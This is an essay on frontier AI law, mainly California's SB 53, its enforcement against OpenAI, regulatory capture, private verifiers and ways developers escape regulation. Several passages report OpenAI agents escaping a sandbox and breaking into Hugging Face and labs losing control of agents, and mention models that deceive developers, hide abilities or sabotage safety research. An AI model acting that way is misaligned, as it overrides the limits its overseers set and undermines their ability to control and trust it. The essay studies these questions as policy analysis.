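The first public dispute under SB 53 was over the meaning of a company's safety framework. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity at launch, although the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached that threshold.

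Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

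OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the point in the safety report it published with the model, writing that the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that its tests had found no such autonomy and that its Safety Advisory Group had agreed.

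Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also said an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not definitively measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

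OpenAI lacked firm evidence about the model's cyber abilities, so it assumed they were high. It also lacked a firm test of autonomy, but here it accepted indirect evidence that autonomy was low, so it did not have to apply the extra safeguards. Its reading of the framework has some logic, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI settled what its own rule meant in a document released with the product the rule was supposed to govern.

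The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty for the release is publicly known. The office may have found no violation, may still be investigating, or may have had more urgent work.

A court would have to decide whose reading of a safety framework counts. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and doing the same with safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write clearly. If judges instead accepted any reasonable reading by the developer, vague drafting would become a defence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a good-faith exemption in SB 53 that covers false or misleading statements. That exemption would not obviously excuse a company that failed to follow its own framework because it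 had sincerely misread it.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. A developer only has to choose a plan, describe it honestly, and either follow it or change it.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's main action against a frontier developer over safety has relied on older laws. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

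Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and said the department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. This resembles the conduct that SB 53 penalizes, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists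 only two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. California's unfair-competition law covers unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI could not amend a court order the way it can amend its framework. Fines under the older laws are less predictable, because the total depends on how the court counts violations. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, against a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by two defendants, the fines would total $400,000. If it instead counted each person misled by a deceptive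 statement as a violation, a single defendant would owe $1 billion for misleading 400,000 people.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit singled out his company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

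Private groups cannot sue to enforce SB 53, as the National Law Review notes. On 12 November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, instead sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies under the unfair-competition law. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks a court order rather than damages.

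By early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit specifically under SB 53 was publicly known. That is weak evidence of how well developers comply, because the state keeps incident reports and internal risk summaries confidential. According to ZwillGen, the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymized yearly figures on critical safety incidents in 2027. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, citing a Reuters interview, reports that Bonta is hiring for this work and building his office's expertise through a programme on AI oversight and accountability.

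### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

Anthropic, like OpenAI, now has two safety documents. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary.

One likely reason is that the voluntary policy and the law cover different risks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. SB 53's catastrophic risks include help with nuclear weapons and serious autonomous cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A developer that drops either subject from its voluntary policy must still address it in its legal document. Separate documents also let Anthropic revise its voluntary policy often and include ambitious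 goals without risking a fine each time it misses one.

The division could lead readers to assume, wrongly, that the state enforces the more ambitious document. The voluntary policy could still have legal consequences, since Bonta's suit against OpenAI treats a company's general assurances about safety as possible deception. The voluntary policy is also stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because a third party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments.

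### The incentive to promise less

If a state can punish companies for breaking their promises, a cautious company may make fewer promises. Suppose a promise earns a developer $5 million in goodwill, and the developer sees a 10 percent chance of later wanting to break it. A $1 million fine adds an expected cost of at most $100,000, so the developer still makes the promise. But if a breach would also bring a lawsuit and publicity costing $80 million, the expected cost is over $8 million, and the developer's lawyers will probably advise against making the promise.

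SB 53's fines are too small to make developers keep expensive promises, and for the same reason they are too small to discourage developers from making promises. Developers have even less reason to avoid making promises because they can amend their frameworks to withdraw a promise before they break it. A law that made amendment harder would hold developers more firmly to their frameworks but give them more reason to promise little.

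The timing of some changes fits the worry. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. However, it gave competition as its main reason and had a separate document for its legal duties. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025 and xAI had weakened its framework by August, both before Newsom signed the law. Competition is enough to explain these changes. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which from outside would look much like an effect of the law.

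In August 2026, OpenAI urged California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. OpenAI said its own stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A statutory duty, unlike a promise in OpenAI's own framework, would impose similar burdens on its rivals. A developer may therefore promise less voluntarily and still support stricter rules for everyone.

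No known published study compares frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect. Researchers could use Stelling and colleagues' 2025 grades for twelve frameworks as a baseline and apply the same 65 criteria to the current versions. They would need to grade each company's legal and voluntary documents separately, since a company may only have moved a promise from one to the other. Comparing large developers with those below California's revenue threshold might help separate the law's effect from that of competition, but the result would be uncertain with so few companies.

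An official minimum, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce the harm from weak promises. It would have to cover the most important safeguards, because developers could still drop any promise that went beyond it.

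## The objection that regulation is too slow and is captured by industry

An official minimum standard protects the public only if officials keep it up to date and write it independently of the companies it binds. Critics of regulation doubt that officials can do either, arguing that AI changes faster than legislatures act and that the largest developers will shape whatever rules emerge.

### How far AI moved while California legislated

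State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its successor, SB 53, took effect about 23 months later, on 1 January 2026. METR tracks AI progress with a "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months. At that rate, the time horizon doubles 5.75 times in 23 months, so models could handle tasks roughly 50 times longer by the time California had a law in force.

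The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's estimate of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 gives a tenfold increase, while its January 2026 estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024 gives a more than two-hundredfold increase. The tasks are mostly software work, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set. A model with a horizon fifty times longer is also not necessarily fifty times more dangerous.

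A duty to report serious incidents applies to a model that works for a minute and to one that works for a day, so the law does not become fifty times more outdated either. The computing threshold of 10^26 operations has aged worse, because small models such as o1-mini can also be capable.

The 23 months also include a veto. Counting from the veto to SB 53's effective date gives 15 months, or about a thirteenfold increase. That is still slow compared with Anthropic, which took its safety policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. But a developer can drop a promise just as quickly, before it becomes burdensome, and it can't get a statute repealed in the week before a release.

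Amodei thinks legislation is often slow for good reason, since governments have "grave powers" that they should seldom use in haste. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 he took this as a reason to begin with disclosure. By June 2026 he worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. At one doubling every four months, the length of tasks AI can complete grows eightfold in a year.

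Legislators have several ways to keep a law current, and each carries a risk:

| Remedy | How it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated rulemaking, as in New York's RAISE Act | An agency can update technical rules without a new statute | Lobbying moves to an agency that few voters watch |
| Updatable thresholds, as in SB 1047 | Officials can change which models the law covers | Officials may loosen the threshold, and under the FRONTIER Act they could only loosen it |
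| Emergency powers, as in the FRONTIER Act | An official can stop a dangerous release without waiting for legislators | The official may punish or spare a company for political reasons |
| Sunset clauses, as in the June 2026 House draft | Legislators must reconsider the law by a fixed date | Opponents can end the law by blocking its renewal |

Another approach is to license private verifiers. According to the Institute for Law & AI, supporters argue that verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, and that competition would make them keep their standards current. Like the first three remedies in the table, this approach gives discretion to people whom a developer might influence.

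### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry might want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitute products or official price-fixing. It would often prefer barriers over subsidies, because subsidies would attract new firms that would take a share. His examples included quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 per person, too little for most people to organize against.

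Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railways mainly on short hauls, so he expected railways to fight hardest for low limits where their hauls were short. Limits were lower in those states, and higher where farmers owned more trucks and where roads were better. For four-wheeled trucks, these three factors explained about half the variation between states. But a regulator who cared only about the public would also have allowed heavier trucks on better roads, so the pattern doesn't show that industry wrote all the rules.

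Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article now most closely associated with it. The phrase has since become a common explanation for almost any regulatory failure. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should:

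1. State what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could refute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

The test is strict because every regulation makes somebody richer, so showing that someone profited from a rule does little to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view. The letter shows only that one interested observer expected capture, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that capture occurred.

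California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 shows how hard it is to prove capture. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass death. OpenAI and the state's chamber of commerce opposed the ban, and SB 53 dropped it. If the public interest requires such a ban, capture is plausible but unproven. Governor Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and someone who considers the ban too vague to enforce would deny that the public lost anything.

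Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a regulation's benefits, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation or with something else entirely in its place. If industry did weaken California's law, the result looks like weak capture, because the state now receives incident reports that developers did not previously have to file.

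### How AI companies influence policy

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists several features of AI that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and a high concentration of resources. Officials who know they lack expertise ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies. Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that an AI regulator would also face pressure from groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and universities. Those groups might push for rules that are too strict.

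The most direct evidence on how industry influences AI policy comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with experts from government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

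| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research and supplying computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about models | 9 |
| Status | Using technical or social prestige | 7 |
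| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared weak rules or none. One said that companies' voluntary safety policies and White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. SB 53 fits that account, since it made developers follow the kind of framework they had invented. Wei and colleagues caution that such influence is not always harmful, and a legislator can adopt a company's good idea without serving the company at the public's expense.

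The interviews record the informed impressions of a small group, some of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, before any US state had a frontier AI law. They cannot show how often lobbying changed a decision. Wei and colleagues also cite figures showing that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 percent of them. That same year, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials were with industry. These figures measure access, and officials may still have rejected much of what they heard.

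In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted industry tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justifications for these tactics included claims that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. But the researchers' categories include breaking or stretching existing law, which Carpenter and Moss would count as capture only if it also redirected regulation. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs.

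### Money in the 2026 elections

Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four of Wei's interviews in early 2024. Two years later, AI money was funding both sides of the dispute over regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports what each main group raised, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports spending and results.

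| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent funders | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who are venture capitalists, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half the money, and other safety advocates |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
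| Supported candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two of the group's races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest victory was in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

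Campaign spending did not reliably win candidates' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Both groups also held back as the election approached. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that they put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

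Companies can win without changing many votes. As NDTV Profit notes, stopping or diluting a bill is much easier than passing one, because a bill must get through both chambers and avoid a veto. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm opposed state regulation and wanted Congress to adopt the White House's preemption framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s Dark Money*. If neither side could pass anything, developers would remain as free as they are now in every state without a frontier law.

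OpenAI has supported the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to the group that helped defeat the act's architect. He withdrew a second planned donation of the same size after many OpenAI employees objected. Employee pressure had helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023, but this time it kept money from the campaign against regulation.

### Whether large developers want rules that hurt smaller ones

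Stigler's theory suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic might support regulation to keep rivals out. Even useful rules can have that effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large firms can afford drug approval more easily than small ones, and the banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

The thresholds that large developers have supported, such as SB 53's $500 million in annual revenue, mostly spare start-ups, but they can disadvantage a challenger just above the line. If compliance costs $25 million a year, a developer with $65 billion in revenue pays 0.04 percent of it, while one with $510 million pays nearly 5 percent. A company with $490 million avoids most of the cost. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by requiring outside verification only above $5 billion in revenue, where $25 million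 would be at most 0.5 percent.

Computing power is a far larger barrier to entry than compliance. One of Wei's interviewees said that worries about regulatory barriers to entry made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition. Another of the three thought developers were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not successfully commercialized their products, but developers have since done so.

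Anthropic's plan is harder to classify, because its spending test would also cover a well-funded challenger with no customers. That might protect Anthropic from competition, but the challenger's model could be just as dangerous as Anthropic's. The thresholds alone are not enough to establish Anthropic's motive, and most of the evidence on industry influence suggests that it leads to weaker rules rather than rules designed to exclude rivals.

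### Boeing and the 737 MAX

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites Boeing as a company that does not decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly. The 737 MAX is a less reassuring example. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in 2017, but under the agency's delegation programme, employees paid by Boeing did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

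Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

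The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation blamed Boeing's design decisions and concealment, and the FAA's weak oversight. It also found conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

If a regulator delegates checks to a company's own employees, those employees may hesitate to delay a product. Moving the work to an independent body would help with that, but a company that hides a change can mislead an independent body too. An AI regulator would therefore need its own access to models and records, and staff able to recognize what a developer had left out.

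The FAA also had powers that officials enforcing SB 53 lack. Boeing still expressed confidence in the aircraft after the second crash. The FAA grounded it three days after that crash, later than several foreign regulators did, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Congress then tightened the rules on delegation. The FAA failed badly before the crashes, but without it, Boeing and the airlines would have decided whether to ground the aircraft in the United States.

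### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

The FRONTIER Act would use licensed outside organizations as verifiers rather than developers' employees. But developers would normally still choose and pay them. The Institute for Law & AI also criticizes this conflict of interest in the state schemes. A verifier that earns $10 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the work for ten years has up to $100 million to lose by being stricter than its competitors.

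One reply is that the developer would not set the standard. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, stresses that under the federal plan the government would decide what risk is acceptable. This helps, but the verifier still has to judge whether a model meets the standard, and interpreting unclear test results favorably could save its client months of delay.

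Fathom, an organization that supports private verifiers, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verification of catastrophic risks should be mandatory, and concedes that a competitive market fits voluntary schemes better. It leaves open whether there should be a single verifier. A single verifier could not lose clients to a more lenient one, but it would have less reason to improve, and developers would need to influence only one body. Government could instead assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a levy on the industry.

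The Institute for Law & AI proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative. In a separate essay, the institute explains that insurers profit from reducing risk. Lower risk lets an insurer win customers with cheaper policies, and each accident it prevents after selling a policy saves it money. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how customers drive.

Insurers may not know enough about AI to do this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they claim exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' safeguards. But CSIS is mainly discussing businesses that use AI. There are only a few frontier developers, so a law could more easily require them to open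 their records to an insurer.

The size of the policy is a harder limit. An insurer, like a developer, gives too little weight to losses beyond what it would have to pay. If the policy covers $10 billion, a $1 trillion catastrophe costs the insurer only a hundredth of what it costs society. The insurer would pay for cheap safeguards but neglect expensive ones that were still worth it for society. Insurance works better for accidents that an insurer could survive, so governments still need powers over the worst risks.

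### Comparing a captured rule with a company's own

Capture is a poor argument for self-governance, since a developer has more influence over its own safety framework than over a law. Wei and colleagues also question whether some corporate warnings about capture are sincere. Their examples include statements by Andreessen, who later helped fund Leading the Future. A law weakened by industry can still require incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and it covers competitors that have made no voluntary commitments.

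A captured law can still be worse than none. The White House's March 2026 framework would have removed state rules on frontier AI without replacing them with specific federal duties. If industry pressure produced such a statute, that would be strong capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A verifier's meaningless certificate could also mislead customers and courts into thinking a dangerous model was safe. In such cases, the public would be better off with the existing state laws, or even with a company's promise that everyone knew to be voluntary.

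Capture is a more serious problem than slowness for the premise that law is free from the commercial pressure boards face. Investors and executives who profit from a faster release can spend some of that profit on lobbying and elections, so the same pressure can weaken a law as well as a company's charter.

A statute is nevertheless harder to overturn than a board's decision. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft helped reverse Altman's dismissal within five days. Repealing a federal law normally takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, and opponents can campaign against it publicly. The obstacles that help companies block a bill would also help its supporters keep it once it had passed.

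This protection is much weaker where officials have discretion. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, and a Commerce Secretary friendly to the industry could never use the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers. Companies can also get rules loosened more easily when officials can update them quickly. Legislators could limit this risk by writing the main duties and penalties into the statute and delegating only details that change fast, such as test methods.

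## Escaping the law: relocation, loopholes and national-security exemptions

Even a firmly worded statute binds only the companies and conduct it covers. A developer can try to escape it by moving work abroad, keeping a product out of a strict market, staying below a legal threshold, or using a model only internally. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage. Governments also exempt some work, especially work for the military.

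### What the EU requires

The European Union places heavier duties on frontier developers than any American state does, so developers have more reason to avoid its law. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

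A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show compliance another way.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the code lets signatories define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. In this respect the code resembles California's SB 53, but the European Commission has stronger remedies than California. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with large fines for refusal. By early December it had held those powers for only four months, less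 time than a contested investigation would normally take, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

### Renting chips abroad

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country and train a model over the internet. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address this loophole.

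A week later the department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of companies subject to export restrictions. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that had faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues cite, Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. The listing came about a year after the case changed hands.

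While officials worked on the loophole, the government was loosening the main rule. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, who would then not need the loophole to use them. By 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

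Chip controls apply to hardware, but a safety law can avoid this problem by applying to sales. The EU AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider trained it. A US developer would also gain little by moving abroad to avoid today's state laws. If compliance costs $25 million a year, as in the earlier example, building a new data centre would cost far more than the move saved.

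Relocation would be more tempting if a law restricted training or internal use, because a developer can do both without having customers in the country that passed it. Amodei's suggested 60-to-90-day wait before a new model helps build its successor would be a restriction of this kind. A company able to train the successor abroad might avoid the wait and still sell the finished model at home, unless the law made compliance a condition of sale.

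### Keeping a product out of a strict market

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release in the EU its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. It objected mainly to how data-protection law applied to training on Europeans' data, and it continued to release text-only models in the EU. When Meta published Llama 3.2 that September, the licence withheld the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU.

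When a company refuses to sell an ordinary consumer product in Europe, Europeans at least avoid the product's risks. Withholding an AI model protects them much less from catastrophic risks. If someone in Texas used a model to design a pathogen, the disease could reach Europe whether or not Europeans could buy the model.

A company can also withhold a product from one market for a short time. The invented developer discussed above, with $65 billion in annual revenue, would gain about $270 million by releasing a model a month early. If an EU rule required the extra month of testing and a fifth of the developer's revenue came from Europe, delaying the launch only there would lose it about $54 million instead of the full $270 million. The model would also be in use elsewhere before the tests were finished.

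### Staying below a threshold

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows how capable a model can be without reaching a legal threshold. A common estimate of the computing power used in training is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of the model's learned numbers (parameters) that are active at once, and D is the number of pieces of text (tokens) it is trained on. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's. Yet R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 a month later, came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, by DeepSeek's own figures.

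DeepSeek was probably saving scarce chips rather than avoiding a law. Motive is hard to establish because engineering that keeps a model below the compute threshold also saves money. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. California officials can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

Thresholds can also be geographic. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Few developers would give up New York's banks and law firms to escape a disclosure law.

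### Using a model without releasing it

Much of AI law follows the pattern of product law, in which a company takes on duties when it sells a product. Kwon and Casper examine internal deployment, their term for a company using a model only within its own organization. They compare the EU's rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025.

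Developers already depend on models to help design new ones. Amodei has said that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Internal models may have weaker safeguards than public ones. Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company can also let an internal model change experimental code or start training runs.

Kwon and Casper's first concern is scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the public report that a release does. Both laws require large developers to address internal risks in their frameworks and to review their assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". It could mean twenty engineers using a model for six months, or a whole company using it for a week. The federal bill would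 forbid developers to deploy a model without complying, but it counts only release outside the developer's custody as deployment, so the ban would not apply to a model used only internally.

Internal models can also change faster than companies have to report on them. A company might assess a model in January, train it further on company code every day in February, and have a considerably more capable model by March. Both state laws let the company decide which changes are large enough to disclose. Suppose it reports any update that improves a test score by at least 10 percent. Ten updates of 5 percent each would raise the score by 63 percent without triggering a report, unless the company measured each one against the last assessment. Quarterly summaries limit this problem, but they need not include the underlying test data.

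The third gap is in what officials know. They cannot usefully ask for a model's records if they don't know the model exists. New York's disclosure statements identify the large developers but not the models they run internally. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

They also argue that internal deployment gives outsiders none of the signals that a public release does. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in only because the agents had left OpenAI's systems. If a model quietly sabotaged safety research inside the company, no outsider would be able to see it.

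European law probably reaches further. The AI Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as "putting into service", and recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, treats a model built into such a system as being on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in operational use inside companies. But the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model that writes code for its successor, though the Commission could reply that the successor is itself a product.

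Even if the Commission won that argument, it might learn little in time. The code of practice requires companies to submit detailed model reports when they place a model on the market. For a model that never leaves the company, Kwon and Casper expect officials to receive mainly a high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act would go further by allowing emergency orders that restrict internal use, but an official would first have to know about the danger.

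### Why companies seldom leave a large market

*AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes governments, like companies, as competing over AI. Companies can exploit differences between national rules, but they also bear the cost of complying with several sets of rules. Governments can harmonize their laws, most easily in groups of countries with similar interests, though the stakes in AI also push them to set their own rules. If governments compete like this, a company's threat to leave may work because a government that fears losing investment may soften its law before any company leaves.

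The opposing argument is that a large market's rules spread to other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". Companies adopt EU standards worldwide because they cannot afford to leave the EU and because making one product costs less than making two. The first reason clearly applies to frontier developers. The hypothetical developer earns $13 billion a year in Europe and would not give that up to save $25 million in compliance costs.

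Even one country can get a developer to change its product. In spring 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check.

Whether it is cheaper to offer one product worldwide than to make a separate version for the EU depends on the rule. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if EU law requires it to test the model for dangerous capabilities or protect its weights, people outside the EU benefit too. Release dates and features are much easier to vary by country. EU rules on testing and security should therefore spread further than EU rules that delay a release, though a developer with no European customers can ignore both.

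### Exemptions for defence and national security

Developers can escape AI rules without a loophole when the rules exempt their work. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Act still covers a system that a company sells to both an army and a bank. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a 2024 treaty that countries outside Europe can also join, excludes national defence altogether. Governments also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law.

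Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy could learn how to defeat a military system from published test results. EU member states have also kept responsibility for their own national security, so the Union had limited authority to regulate it.

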